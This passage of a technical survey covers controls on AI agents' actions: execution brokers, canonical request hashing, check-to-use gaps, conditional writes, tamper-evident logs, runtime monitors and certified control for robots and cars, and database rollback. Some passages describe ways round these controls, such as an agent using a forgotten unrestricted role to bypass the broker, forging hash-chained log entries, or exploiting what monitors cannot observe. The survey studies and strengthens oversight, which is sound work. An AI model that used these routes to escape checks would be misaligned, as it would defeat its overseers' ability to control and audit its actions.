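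The design works only if no other route to the system exists. On AWS, organization-wide rules have to deny high-risk changes unless the request comes from the broker or carries the tags that the broker attaches to its credentials. On Kubernetes, a checkpoint in the cluster has to reject every protected change that lacks a certificate number registered by the broker. An agent could bypass the broker by using a role that someone forgot to restrict or a forgotten administrator password. Human operators deliberately have a second route for emergencies, which the paper leaves outside its security argument. They may well need it when the broker is down, since an outage blocks every agent's changes.

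### One standard form for each request

The broker compares a request with a certificate field by field, but language models can phrase one action in many ways. *Faramesh* (January 2026) therefore converts every request into a standard form before applying any rule. One of its examples has three versions of a request to deploy the payments service to production. One is an English sentence, and the other two are structured requests with different field names, one of which calls the operation "release" instead of "deploy". All three become the same form: operation *deploy*, resource *payments*, environment *production*, and a label for how much the action could affect.

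The system then computes a hash of the standard form, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the form changes. The decision to permit, defer or deny the action refers to this hash, as does the signed permission that the executor requires before it acts. An agent cannot use a permission for one action to perform another, because the hashes differ.

A standard form ensures that different texts requesting the same action get the same authorization answer. *Faramesh* goes too far in saying that authorization cannot be deterministic without a standard form, since a rule applied to raw text always gives the same answer for the same text.

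The drawback is that people now have to trust the converter. In one published trace, it deletes a trailing space from the body of an email. The change is harmless there, but it could matter in a password or a data file. The design rightly passes the standard form to the executor instead of the agent's original request. Otherwise, the action that runs could include something the converter had removed from the approved version.

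Hashes also make it hard to tell a retry from a genuine repeat. *Faramesh* uses the hash to prevent duplicates, and when 64 parallel workers submitted a million copies of one request, the request never ran twice. But an operator may want to restart the same server on Monday and again on Tuesday, and both requests have the same hash unless the standard form includes something that differs, such as the date. *Sovereign Execution Broker* gives every certificate its own single-use number, so a second approval of the same restart counts as a separate one.

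Like the broker, *Faramesh* assumes that every path to execution passes through it, but its test figures on this point are hard to reconcile. In batches of at least 10,000, no attempt to bypass the control layer succeeded. But the paper also reports a "coverage" of 0.9993 without bypass attempts, which by its own definition means that 7 in every 10,000 attempts ran without valid permission. It attributes the shortfall to injected faults and malformed requests, so the shortfall probably includes attempts that the executor blocked.

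### The gap between the check and the action

Drift between a check and the action that relies on it causes what security researchers call a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem. A simple model shows how much the delay matters. If relevant changes arrive at random, at an average rate of *λ* per hour, the probability that at least one arrives within *t* hours is

*P = 1 − e^(−λt)*

With one change an hour and a delay of three minutes, *λt* is 0.05, and there is a 4.9 percent chance that the certificate is out of date. If a person takes an hour to approve the plan, the chance is 63 percent. Because the rates add, a plan that relies on ten resources, each changing once an hour, has a 39 percent chance of being out of date after three minutes.

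Such gaps are common in agents' tasks. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks for language-model agents. In 56 of them, an earlier tool call read something that a later call assumed had not changed. They then merged pairs of tool calls into single tools, so the agent no longer stopped to reason between the check and the action. In the messaging tasks, the average gap fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. If the information changed at random once an hour, that would reduce the chance of acting on old information from about 1 in 2,100 to about 1 in 51,000.

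Lilienthal and Hong call the merged tools atomic, meaning indivisible, but another program can still change the data during the remaining 0.07 seconds. The formula no longer applies if an attacker can tell when the check happens and aims for that moment, or if changes come in clusters, as they do when several people and agents are trying to repair the same system. An outdated check of this kind played a part in the AWS outage of October 2025. There is still little research on how agents are affected. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review from July, lists only two papers on the gap.

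### Writes that succeed only if nothing has changed

The gap exists because reading the state and changing it are separate operations. Many services let a program combine them in a *conditional write*, which succeeds only if the state is unchanged. Suppose a server's configuration is at version 17 when the checker approves a new connection limit. The executor asks the service to write the new limit only if the version is still 17. The service checks the version and writes the limit in a single step, so no other write can happen in between. If the write succeeds, the configuration becomes version 18. If someone else has already changed the configuration, the write fails and the plan goes back to the checker. The executor therefore cannot overwrite a configuration that the checker has not seen, even after a three-minute delay.

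*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) lists several widely used ways to make a write conditional on the current state: the If-Match header in web requests, resource versions in Kubernetes, and condition expressions in Amazon's DynamoDB database. The drift check in *Sovereign Execution Broker* is weaker because the broker reads the state and makes the change in separate calls. On AWS, it typically spends 47 milliseconds between those calls obtaining a credential, and the firewall can change during that time. The state it reads may also be out of date already, since cloud services can take a while to report recent changes.

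A conditional write protects only the items it checks, so it has to check everything the decision relied on. In the firewall example, opening the port is safe because the subnet behind it is still in use. If someone decommissions the subnet, the firewall's own version number may not change, and a write that checks only that number would still succeed. *S-Bus* (2026), a system for coordinating several agents, addresses this case, in which an agent reads one item and then writes to another.

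One way to do this is to record what the agent has read. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026), which concerns agents editing the same files, gives every file a version counter. Before accepting a write, the system compares the versions of all the files the agent has read with the current ones. If any have changed, the agent gets the target file's current content, a list of the outdated files and, if the target file itself has changed, the differences. It also gets a short reservation on the target file, so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's work.

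Such a list is complete only if the system detects every read. *CoAgent* (2026) reports that in tests of *S-Bus*, the system could not detect 74 percent of reads in a software-engineering workload. An agent may also rely on something it read earlier in the conversation, and no tool call will show that it did.

Checking every version can also reject safe writes, because many changes don't matter. If a colleague corrects a spelling mistake in the firewall's description, the version changes but the rule is as safe as before. The write could instead depend on a specific condition, such as opening the port only if the subnet is still in use, so that harmless edits don't cause a rejection. But unlike a version check, such a condition doesn't protect against changes nobody foresaw. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* describes the choice of condition as the open question for agents, since the mechanism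 for enforcing one already exists. For a change that is hard to undo, the version check seems the better default, because an unnecessary rejection only requires another approval.

A system can also lock an item before the agent reads it, so that nobody else can change it until the agent has finished. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) recommends locks where wasting a language-model call is worse than missing a chance to work together on the same item. The lock also helped in a case that write-time checks had missed. An agent read a support ticket and handed it on, and another agent then updated the ticket. The first agent had written nothing, so the system never checked whether its information was current. Locks make others wait or turn them away, and a language model may take a long time to finish. In one workload where a reviewer and an editor competed for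 the same text, the system discarded the reviewer's change in every session, whether it used locks or write-time checks.

### Why physical systems have no exact equivalent

A conditional write works because one service controls every change to the data, but nothing has that control over a robot's surroundings. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for agents that operate a web browser. On the Forbes home page, for example, an advertisement can appear over the spot an agent has decided to click, so the click opens the advertisement. The page runs its own scripts and timers, and browsers give agents no standard way to freeze it while they decide. Jiang and colleagues monitor the page during planning and check it again just before acting, which shortens the gap between observing the page and acting on it from seconds to around a hundred milliseconds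 but does not remove it.

A robot arm has to keep extra distance from people to allow for the time since its last check. A person walking at 1.5 meters per second covers 15 centimeters in a tenth of a second. If the last check is a tenth of a second old, the arm has to stay at least 15 centimeters farther away than the check alone would require, plus the distance the person and the arm cover while it brakes. A movement also takes time, unlike a database write, which happens all at once, so someone can step into the arm's path after it has correctly started to move. The controller therefore has to keep checking until the movement ends.

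A locked fence around a robot arm is closer to a database lock, since it prevents a change instead of detecting one. The fence keeps people out but does not stop a part from slipping in the gripper.

### Records written before and after

If an executor records an action only after it finishes, a crash can leave an unrecorded change. Executors usually avoid this by recording the intent before acting. After a restart, an intent with no recorded outcome marks an action that may or may not have happened. The system can also use these entries to identify steps it may have to compensate for.

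*Sovereign Execution Broker* uses the stored single-use number as the record of intent. The developers crashed the broker 50 times. In 25 of the crashes, the broker had not yet called the target service, and no change took place. In the other 25, it had already sent the service a token derived from the certificate. After restarting, it used the token to check with the service whether the change had gone through, and it recorded all 25 outcomes correctly.

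Some services offer no such lookup. For these, the broker treats the certificate as used, and the agent has to apply for another. The new certificate produces a new token, so the service would not recognize a repeated request as a repeat. A payment that went through just before the crash could go through again unless the checker first determines what happened.

### A chain of three entries

An audit record is of little use if someone can quietly edit it. In a *hash chain*, each entry's hash is calculated from its content and the previous entry's hash, so changing an old entry affects every later hash. A toy version is small enough to work by hand. Let *xᵢ* be the number in entry *i*, start with *c₀* = 0, and calculate

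*cᵢ = (31 × cᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ) mod 997*

where "mod 997" means the remainder after dividing by 997. Suppose the checker approved a connection limit of 400, but a fault in the executor set it to 500:

| Entry | Content | Number | Chain value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The checker approved a limit of 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 2 | The executor wrote a limit of 500 | 500 | 936 |
| 3 | The server reported a limit of 500 | 500 | 603 |

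A forger changes entry 2 to 400 to hide the fault. An auditor recalculates the entry's chain value, gets 836 instead of 936, and knows that something is wrong. If the forger replaces 936 with 836, entry 3 no longer fits, because its chain value should now be 494. The forger must therefore also change entry 3 to 400 and set its chain value to 394. The whole chain is then consistent, and the auditor can detect the forgery only by comparing the final value with the original, 603, saved somewhere the forger could not reach. Deleting entry 3 also leaves a consistent chain, and the auditor can detect the deletion by the same comparison.

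Anyone can find different numbers that give the same result in the toy formula. Real systems use cryptographic hash functions, for which nobody knows a practical way to find different content with the same hash.

Each entry in the trace that *Faramesh* prints contains the policy version, the decision, the time, and hashes of the action, the system's state and the previous entry. *Sovereign Execution Broker* signs its records instead, and its published database tables have no field for a previous hash. A signature reveals changes to a record and identifies the key that signed it, but it doesn't reveal the deletion of a whole record, so the broker depends on its database to keep every record. A log with both signatures and a hash chain would reveal both changes and deletions, as long as someone outside the system keeps the latest hash.

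### Replay, and what a log leaves open

The trace from *Faramesh* also includes a replay of an old decision, in which the system deferred a request to send an email until a person approved it. Replaying the request with the same policy and state gives the same decision, while a stricter policy or a changed state leads to a denial. Replay repeats only the decision, so no email goes out and the language model does not run again.

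To replay a decision, the auditor needs the actual policy and state. A hash can confirm that a saved copy of the state is the right one, but nobody can reconstruct the state from it, so an operator who keeps only hashes will have an intact log that can't be replayed. A full copy of the state for every decision takes up space and may contain personal data, so it makes sense to save only the parts that the rules use.

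An intact, signed chain shows the order in which the system made its entries and which key approved each action. It also shows that nobody has altered the entries since the outside party last noted the hash. If three administrators share a key, the log cannot show which of them used it. The timestamps come from the clock of the machine that wrote the entries.

The chain also preserves false entries. If the executor sets a limit of 500 but records 400, the hash protects the false figure. This is a reason to record what the server itself reports, as in entry 3. Replay cannot reveal a wrong rule either, such as the mistyped maximum of 5,000, because it applies the same rule again.

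A log doesn't record actions that bypassed it. To find them, an auditor has to compare the log with a second source, such as the cloud provider's own list of changes. Any change on that list without a matching certificate bypassed the log. In *Sovereign Execution Broker*, the AWS credentials carry the certificate number and the single-use number as tags, so the comparison is straightforward if the provider's list includes the tags.

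### The logging duty in European law

Under the European Union's AI Act, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The full text, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, requires logs that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and that support monitoring once the system is on the market and in use. For remote biometric identification, it requires the logs to include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

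This duty does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed it after delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national supervision. The duty will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the act lists as high-risk, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

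The amendment also removed machinery, which includes many industrial robots, from the products these requirements apply to directly. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by August 2, 2028.

Article 12 does not mention hash chains, signatures, replay or recording intent before an action. A high-risk system could comply with the article by keeping an ordinary log file that its administrator can edit.

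## What can be proved when the environment differs from the model

A certified plan can fail even without drift, if the environment model was wrong from the start.

Suppose a car is traveling at 20 meters per second (72 km/h) toward a stationary obstacle 40 meters away, and its plan is to brake fully at once. At speed *v* and constant deceleration *a*, the stopping distance is

*d = v² / 2a*

The checker's model uses a deceleration of 6 m/s², a reasonable figure for a dry road. At 20 m/s, the car would then need about 33 meters to stop, which is less than the distance to the obstacle, so the checker certifies the plan. If the road is wet and the brakes achieve only 3 m/s², the car needs 67 meters. It hits the obstacle at about 46 km/h, even though the proof is correct and the executor did exactly what the checker approved.

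Any deceleration of at least 5 m/s² stops the car within 40 meters, so the plan doesn't need 6 m/s². A certificate that states this weaker requirement is more useful because it gives a monitor a definite condition to check.

A designer could instead put the worst case into the model. A car that always leaves enough room to stop at a deceleration of 3 m/s² is safe on dry and wet roads, but it keeps twice the distance it needs on a dry road, and that distance, 67 meters, may still be too short on ice. Any worst case the designer picks will leave some conditions outside the model, so the system needs a way to detect them.

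### A monitor derived from the proof

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, derive that check from the verified model itself. Their running example is a water tank that must never overflow. The tank holds at most *m* liters and currently contains *x*. A controller sets the net flow *f*, in liters per second, and decides again after at most *ε* seconds. The model lets it choose any flow that satisfies

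*−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x) / ε*

The upper limit on the flow is the rate that would just fill the tank by the next decision. Mitsch and Platzer prove that a tank that starts with between 0 and *m* liters stays in that range as long as the water level changes exactly according to the flow.

Real valves stick and real pipes leak. At every reading, the monitor therefore takes the previous amount *x⁻* and the current amount *x* and tests whether the model has any run that leads from one to the other. Answering that question directly would mean solving differential equations while the system is running. ModelPlex instead uses a theorem prover beforehand to reduce the question to arithmetic. For the tank, with *t* as the time since the last decision, the result is:

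*−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x⁻) / ε,  x = x⁻ + f·t,  x⁻ ≥ 0,  x ≥ 0,  0 ≤ t ≤ ε*

The theorem prover also proves that this arithmetic is a correct test of the model. Writing the arithmetic by hand is risky because it is easy to check a condition only at the end of an interval when it must also hold at the beginning.

Each successful check extends the proof by one step. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study of a safety model for self-driving cars, states the general rule. If the earlier state satisfied the proof's starting condition, and the monitor's formula holds for the earlier and later states together, then the later state has the proven safety property. In the notation used above for plans, the monitor tests whether the actual execution *r* still belongs to *Runs(M, π)*. When a check fails, the tank may well be safe, but the proof no longer shows that it is.

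The equation for the water level needs some slack, since no sensor is exact and the model ignores effects such as friction in the pipes. The monitor raises false alarms if the slack is too small and misses real faults if it is too large. Mitsch and Platzer treat frequent alarms as a sign that the model needs revising.

A monitor that checked the safety condition directly would raise an alarm only when the tank held more than *m* liters, after it had already overflowed.

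### Time and room for a fallback

An alarm helps only if the system can still act on it. The usual response is a *fallback*, a simpler action or controller that takes over from the normal one. Whether the fallback works depends on how far the situation has deteriorated when it starts.

Suppose the tank holds 10 liters, contains 9, and the controller decides every 2 seconds. The model then allows an inflow of up to 0.5 liters per second. The controller chooses 0.2, but a valve sticks and the real inflow is 0.45. At the next reading, the model predicts 9.4 liters but the sensor reports 9.9. The monitor detects the mismatch, and the fallback can start draining the tank.

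If the controller had chosen 0.5 and the valve had added the same 0.25, the tank would have needed room for 10.5 liters before the next reading. The monitor would have raised its alarm after the overflow. The verified model allowed both choices.

Mitsch and Platzer therefore use three monitors. A *controller monitor* checks each decision before it reaches the valves and replaces a forbidden one with a default that they have proved safe. A *model monitor* makes the comparison between readings described above. A *prediction monitor* asks, before each action, whether a limited departure from the model could make the system unsafe before the next decision. If the real flow can differ from the chosen one by at most *δ*, a choice passes when

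*f ≤ (m − x) / ε − δ*

With *δ* = 0.25, the limit for the tank falls from 0.5 to 0.25 liters per second. A choice of 0.2 passes but 0.5 does not, so a stuck valve can no longer fill the tank before the model monitor detects the fault.

The limit *δ* is also an assumption about the environment, though a weaker one than assuming the model is exact. Mitsch and Platzer state that no guarantee is possible if the real system can depart from the model without limit. Their monitors would still detect a departure at the next reading and start the fallback, but only as a best effort. The fallback also has to work while the fault persists. Draining at 1 liter per second still empties the tank if the flow is off by 0.25 liters per second, but not if the drain is blocked.

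A monitor always detects a violation of the model somewhat late. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) notes that the monitor observes the violation through its physical effects, and that recovery in the model depends on a fallback that acts when the violation starts.

The braking car has the same problem, but more severely. Half a second after it starts to brake, the model predicts a speed of 17 m/s, but the car is doing 18.5. A monitor could easily detect the difference, but the car now has 30 meters left and needs 57, so it can't stop in time. It would have had to start braking at least 67 meters away, or have another way out, such as an empty lane. A monitor can remove the need to always keep 67 meters only if it detects poor grip before the car relies on good grip, for example because the wheels slipped at the previous traffic light.

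### A simple controller in reserve

The *Simplex* architecture, developed by Lui Sha and described in *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021), runs two controllers in parallel. One delivers high performance and may contain components that nobody can verify, such as neural networks. The other is simple, conservative and carefully built. The designer defines a *safe region*, which excludes outcomes such as collisions, and a smaller *recovery region* inside it. The recovery region contains the states from which the simple controller can always keep the system safe. When the system reaches the boundary of the recovery region, the simple controller takes over.

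For the car, the simple controller might do nothing but brake. If the brakes take *τ* seconds to respond, the recovery region contains every state in which the gap *g* satisfies

*g ≥ v·τ + v² / 2a*

At 20 m/s, with a half-second response and 3 m/s² of braking, the car needs 77 meters to stop. At 60 meters from the obstacle, it has not hit anything and is still in the safe region, but the braking controller can no longer prevent a collision. The handover therefore has to happen at 77 meters plus the distance the car covers between two checks.

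The Boeing 777 has such an arrangement. Its main controller is complex and highly optimized, and a secondary controller, based on the older 747's control laws, keeps the aircraft within the 747's flight envelope. Engineers call this pattern *runtime assurance*. The system that pulls some fighter jets up before they hit the ground is another example.

Simplex removes the need to trust the complex controller, but the recovery region still comes from a model. If the designer assumes braking at 6 m/s², the boundary at 20 m/s is 43 meters. On a wet road, the simple controller would then take over too late to avoid a crash by braking, however carefully it was built. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that Simplex monitors check the controller's decisions, while ModelPlex monitors also check that the physical system complies with the model. Mitsch and Platzer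 combine the two by placing their ModelPlex monitors in a Simplex arrangement.

### Fresh evidence for every action

Simplex also assumes that the system interprets its sensors correctly. Both controllers use the same interpretation, so if a neural network fails to detect a pedestrian, both plan as if nobody were there. Jackson and colleagues consider this the main weakness of the architecture for cars, where recognizing obstacles is harder and more error-prone than steering around them. Engineers also have no clear specification to verify the network against, since they use machine learning for this job because nobody can write one.

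A monitor with its own simple perception doesn't solve the problem either. Jackson and colleagues want a monitor that is small enough to verify, intervenes only when necessary, and prevents accidents across a wide range of conditions. They argue that a conventional monitor for a car can't have all three properties. For example, if a car uses LiDAR, which measures distances with laser beams, snowflakes will reflect some of the beams. A simple monitor could brake whenever at least 10 percent of the measured points are close, but it would miss a motorcycle that fills less than 10 percent of the view. With a lower threshold, it would brake for snow on an empty road. A monitor that could tell snow from motorcycles would be too complicated to verify.

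Their alternative, *certified control*, relies on the same principle as proof-carrying code, that checking a justification is easier than finding one. The main controller must justify each action with a certificate containing the proposed action, sensor readings and, where necessary, an interpretation of those readings. Each sensor signs its own readings, so the controller can select readings but cannot invent them. The monitor checks whether the selected readings support the action.

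To continue straight ahead, the controller removes the points it believes to be snow and submits the rest. The monitor then checks three things:

- No point is closer than the car's stopping distance.
- The points span the whole width and height of the lane.
- The gaps between neighboring points are below fixed limits.

The safety argument is geometric. Each point shows that a laser beam traveled that far without hitting anything. If the beams are at most 10 centimeters apart horizontally and 20 vertically, an upright obstacle larger than that in both directions would have blocked at least one of them. If the controller mistakes an obstacle for snow and removes its points, it leaves a hole in the pattern, and the monitor rejects the certificate.

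Jackson and colleagues built this on a one-tenth-scale model car. When they used confetti to simulate snow, the monitor accepted certificates that the road was clear. They then changed the controller so that it wrongly filtered out plastic cables representing fallen branches, and the monitor rejected the certificate because of the resulting hole. The monitor had 32 lines of code, and the controller had 2,162, including its libraries. The team proved by hand that the monitor's code meets its specification and used an automatic solver to check the geometric argument for up to 100 points. The experiments are small, and their best evidence is how much shorter the monitor is than the controller, because a person can read and verify 32 lines.

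The guarantee is weaker than "the road is clear". A tall pole thinner than the gap between beams can go undetected, and so can a thin object that leans. A paper bag and a falling rock can leave the same hole in the scan, so the monitor stops the car for both. The prototype did not authenticate the readings, although timing tests suggested that signatures would be fast enough, at 1.4 milliseconds to sign and verify 100 points with a shared secret. A signature would also have to cover the time of the reading, or a faulty controller could submit a genuine scan from ten seconds earlier.

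The certificate also relies on a stopping distance that LiDAR cannot measure. The prototype used a fixed stopping distance based on the car's top speed because it could not measure its speed accurately enough. Signed readings can establish that the next 40 meters are clear, but whether 40 meters is enough still depends on the brakes and the road. Certified control therefore replaces trust in perception with evidence, but it still depends on the same braking model.

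The controller also bears the burden of proof, so a bug that prevents it from assembling a good certificate stops a car that could safely have continued. Jackson and colleagues defend this arrangement as normal practice in critical systems but concede that it causes trouble when the intervention is itself risky. They give the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, whose guidance system shut down after detecting an error.

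### Assumptions for some actions, measurements for others

Requiring evidence for every action can be slow, and many actions do not need it. A robot that reaches for a spare part and finds the shelf empty loses only a few seconds. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) bases a method called *asymmetric knowledge-level replanning* on the difference between actions that need evidence and actions that do not.

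The example is a rover that maintains an uncrewed base near the Moon's south pole. A power unit has shut down because one of its modules failed. The inventory lists a spare, but the spare is broken too. The only working modules are in units that are switched on, and removing one permanently damages its connector, so the rover needs permission from Earth. A reply takes about five minutes, and Earth will soon set below the horizon. A language model plans the repair, and the method treats the model as completely untrusted.

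The executor keeps a *knowledge state* that marks every fact as true, false or undecided. Only trusted initial knowledge, such as surveyed locations, and physical measurements can change it. The executor never updates it from the inventory or the planner's output. After each action, the executor compares sensor data with every expected effect and marks the effect as verified, refuted or unverified. An unverified effect becomes undecided in the knowledge state, even if it was previously marked true or false.

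The executor then applies different rules to the two kinds of action:

- It runs a reversible action if none of the action's preconditions is known to be false.
- It runs an irreversible action only if every one of its preconditions is known to be true.

The rover is allowed to try to pick up the spare based only on the inventory. If the attempt fails, it must measure the unverified facts it relied on before relying on them again. Before it removes a module from a live unit, it must have measured every precondition for the removal, including permission from Earth.

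If some preconditions of an irreversible action are undecided, the executor looks for the sequence of measurements that settles them all before their deadlines and uses the fewest resources. The order can matter. Asking Earth for permission takes 308.5 seconds, so if Earth sets 925 seconds into the mission, the rover has to send the request by 616.5 seconds. Suppose that at 614 seconds the rover needs both this permission and a part's serial number, which takes 5.7 seconds to read. The executor sends the request first, because reading the number first would delay the request to 619.7 seconds, too late for an answer.

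Huang and colleagues prove three theorems about this method, with different assumptions.

The safety guarantee is that no irreversible action starts while one of its preconditions is false, regardless of what the planner proposes or how wrong the inventory is. The proof is by induction on updates to the knowledge state. The knowledge state is correct at the start, each measurement writes a correct value into it, and no other fact changes unnoticed. Any precondition it marks as true is therefore true in the world.

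The theorem assumes that the trusted initial knowledge and every conclusive measurement are correct. It also assumes that actions change only what their contracts list, and that only certain declared facts, such as whether a breaker has tripped, can change on their own. The executor reads those facts immediately before each action, and the theorem assumes that they do not change before the action starts, although such changes are a problem for software agents. The theorem covers only the moment when the action starts.

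The most important assumption is that measurements are sound, because the method relies entirely on the sensors rather than the planner. This is an improvement, since engineers can test a sensor before launch but have no comparable test for everything a language model might propose. No sensor is perfect, however, and in the simulated rover 0.7 percent of readings were wrong. The assumption was therefore strictly false there, although no hazardous action resulted.

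When an irreversible action still has undecided preconditions, any equally cautious method that decides from the same knowledge must spend a minimum amount of time settling them. The executor's measurements take exactly this minimum, unless an ordinary action could have settled one of the preconditions in less time as a side effect. The theorem covers only the time spent measuring. If the rover has to put down its cargo before it can read a serial number, the detour can take far longer than the reading.

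If no sequence of measurements can determine in time whether an action's preconditions are met, the executor enters a safe hold that Huang and colleagues call a *certified hold*. The executor identifies the blocked action and certifies that no equally cautious method could perform it during the rest of the mission. For this certification, they assume that every fact the executor cannot read automatically, except permission from Earth, has a sensor without a deadline.

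The certificate applies to the action and does not prove that the mission is impossible. The published algorithm stops whenever Earth refuses a request, so a planner that requested unnecessary permission could end a mission that had another solution. The NOPLAN result, which Shrestha and colleagues obtain by exhaustive search, is stronger in this respect because it rules out every plan in the model.

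*Completion.* Every run eventually ends, either with measurements that confirm the goal or in a certified hold. If no action fails and every measurement is conclusive, the run ends within

*N = 4|P| + 2|A| + C + 2*

rounds of planning, where |*P*| is the number of facts, |*A*| the number of sensing actions, and *C* the largest number of changes that can occur on their own. For a power repair with 355 facts, *N* is 1,523, which is a proof that the run ends and no estimate of how long it takes.

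Completion requires everything that safety requires, the sensors assumed for the certified hold, and three more conditions. First, each action must have some chance of working and of producing conclusive evidence. Second, at each point in the run, there must be a solution and a way to reach every sensor whose deadline has not passed. Third, the planner must find a valid plan whenever one exists. Nobody can prove this third condition for a language model, so Huang and colleagues also limit the number of actions and planner calls. These limits do not affect the safety theorem, which holds even if the planner is useless.

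The method also depends on correctly classifying actions as reversible or irreversible. In the model, a reversible action whose precondition is false stops without changing anything. Picking and placing counted as reversible, but in the simulated runs the rover sometimes dropped a part on the ground, where none of its skills could pick it up.

### Certifying again during operation

A fallback keeps the system safe for the moment, but a person or program must then decide whether it can resume work. If the car detects that its brakes deliver only 3 m/s², a checker can repeat the calculation with the new figure. The car can now stop within forty meters from speeds up to 15.5 m/s, so it can continue at a lower speed with a new certificate.

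In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (2018), Fisher, Collins and colleagues propose *self-certification*, in which a system continually assesses whether it is still within the bounds for which people certified it. They do not expect the system to certify itself again. If it is about to leave those bounds, it should act to keep the problem from getting worse.

The system needs two descriptions. A *safety model*, taken from the original certification documents, records the limits and assumptions of the approval. A *self model* records what each component should be able to do, and the system updates it as parts wear out or break. For example, a drone must send its flight status to the operator at least once a second. In the self model, the antenna works if and only if the drone can both send and receive. When the drone registers that the antenna is damaged, a monitor infers that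 the drone can no longer send and reports a violation.

That conclusion does not follow. Given the rule "the antenna works only if the drone can send and receive", a broken antenna implies that sending or receiving has failed, possibly only receiving. Fisher and colleagues allow for this case at the next step, where the drone's decision-making software determines that the drone can still send and therefore still meets the requirement. The false alarm resulted from too little detail in the self model, and separate entries for sending and receiving would have prevented it.

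Fisher and colleagues discuss recertification in the full sense only briefly. After a repair or a change of components, engineers can verify the system again with the new component's specification. Their proposal has the monitors written by hand at first, because safety documents are long, informal and hard to translate automatically. They stress that certification is a legal decision by an independent body, so a new proof does not by itself renew it.

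A system that updates its own model could also make an update that wrongly allows it to continue. After one good stop on a dry patch, the car might go back to assuming it can brake at 6 m/s² while most of the road is still wet. It would be safer to let the system lower its assumed deceleration by itself but require a person's approval to raise it again.

### Departures that a monitor cannot detect

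All these methods rely on noticing that something is wrong, and a monitor can react only to what reaches it. Let *O(w)* be everything the monitor receives when the world is in state *w*. If

*O(w₁) = O(w₂)*

then the monitor gives the same verdict in both states. When one is safe and the other is not, it must either stop the system in both or let it continue in both. The rock and the paper bag are such a pair. A better proof would not help, because the information that separates them never arrives.

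A faulty sensor can create the same problem in the water tank. Suppose the level sensor always reads 1 liter too low. The model monitor compares successive readings, so the error cancels out, and a change from 8 to 8.4 fits the model just as well as a change from 9 to 9.4. The tank passes every check until it overflows at a reading of 9 liters. Similarly, Fisher and colleagues note that a system can easily tell when a sensor that should report 20 times a second slows to 10, but that a sensor delivering wrong values at the right rate is harder to catch.

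A second sensor helps if it fails in different ways from the first. A float switch at the rim of the tank would detect the rising water even if the level sensor read low. Two level sensors of the same type might both read low for the same reason.

The executor misses other departures because the model has no term for them. In several of the lunar repairs, the power unit overheats because a shutter is closed, but no declared fact connects the shutter to the breaker. The executor can measure that the breaker has tripped again but cannot derive why. This only delays the repair, because resetting a breaker is reversible and the language model can look for the cause. An unlisted condition that made it dangerous to remove a module would be more serious. The executor would verify every precondition on its list, and the safety theorem would hold, but the action could still cause harm.

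Certified control and the lunar method reduce the problem by requiring positive evidence. Missing data blocks the action, so nobody has to foresee every way a sensor might fail to deliver it. But someone still has to decide in advance what evidence to require. Fisher and colleagues similarly criticize certification as a whole for often assuming that the set of hazards a system will meet is finite, can be identified beforehand, and will not change during the system's life.

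In *Summarising a Framework for the Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2021), Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues propose preparing for unforeseen situations by dividing a system into three layers. The bottom layer handles immediate reactions, such as keeping a drone stable, and the middle layer follows explicit rules, such as the rules of the air. The top layer applies general principles and priorities when the rules don't fit, and may decide to break a rule. Fisher and colleagues found that existing standards were not ready for this. The few that mentioned autonomy seemed to assume either that a human operator could quickly step in or that the system made no decisions of its own in unanticipated situations. The top layer also depends on the same sensors as the other layers to detect when the rules no longer fit.

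## When actions can be undone and what rollback guarantees

When a monitor halts a plan partway, the actions that have already run stay in effect until something reverses them. *Restoration* puts back the exact earlier state. *Compensation* is a new action that offsets an earlier one without erasing it. A refund, for example, returns a customer's money, but the customer was without it in the meantime, and the bank statement shows both payments.

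### Exact undo in a database

A database can restore an earlier state exactly as long as the change is not yet final. It groups changes into *transactions*, each of which takes effect either completely or not at all. Suppose a bank transfers $100 from account A, which holds $500, to account B, which holds $200. If the power failed between the two changes, $100 would disappear. The database therefore writes every change to a log on permanent storage before it changes the stored accounts:

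| Entry | Content | Old value | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transfer starts | | |
| 2 | Account A | 500 | 400 |
| 3 | Account B | 200 | 300 |
| 4 | Transfer committed | | |

The transfer becomes final, or *commits*, when entry 4 reaches permanent storage. After a crash, the database looks for that entry. If it is missing, the database *undoes* the transfer by working backwards through the log, writing 200 to B and then 500 to A. If it is there, the database *redoes* the transfer by writing 400 to A and 300 to B, because the new values may have existed only in memory before the crash. The database logs its undo steps too, so after a second crash it can continue where it stopped. IBM's experimental database System R, which Gray (1981) describes, already had a log with undo and redo.

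Before the transfer commits, the database can safely restore the old balances because it controls everything the transfer affects. Every read and write passes through the database, which normally prevents other transactions from using the new balances until the commit, for example by locking both accounts. After the commit, other transactions can use the new balances. If someone then deposited $50 in account A, restoring the old balance of $500 would erase the deposit.

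### Long tasks as a series of steps

Locks work badly for long tasks. If a travel agency's transaction locks a flight and then waits an hour for the customer to choose a hotel, nobody else can book that flight in the meantime. Large transactions also tend to deadlock, which means they wait for each other in a circle. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) cites an analysis in which deadlocks increase with the fourth power of transaction size, so a transaction that uses twice as many objects would run into 16 times as many deadlocks.

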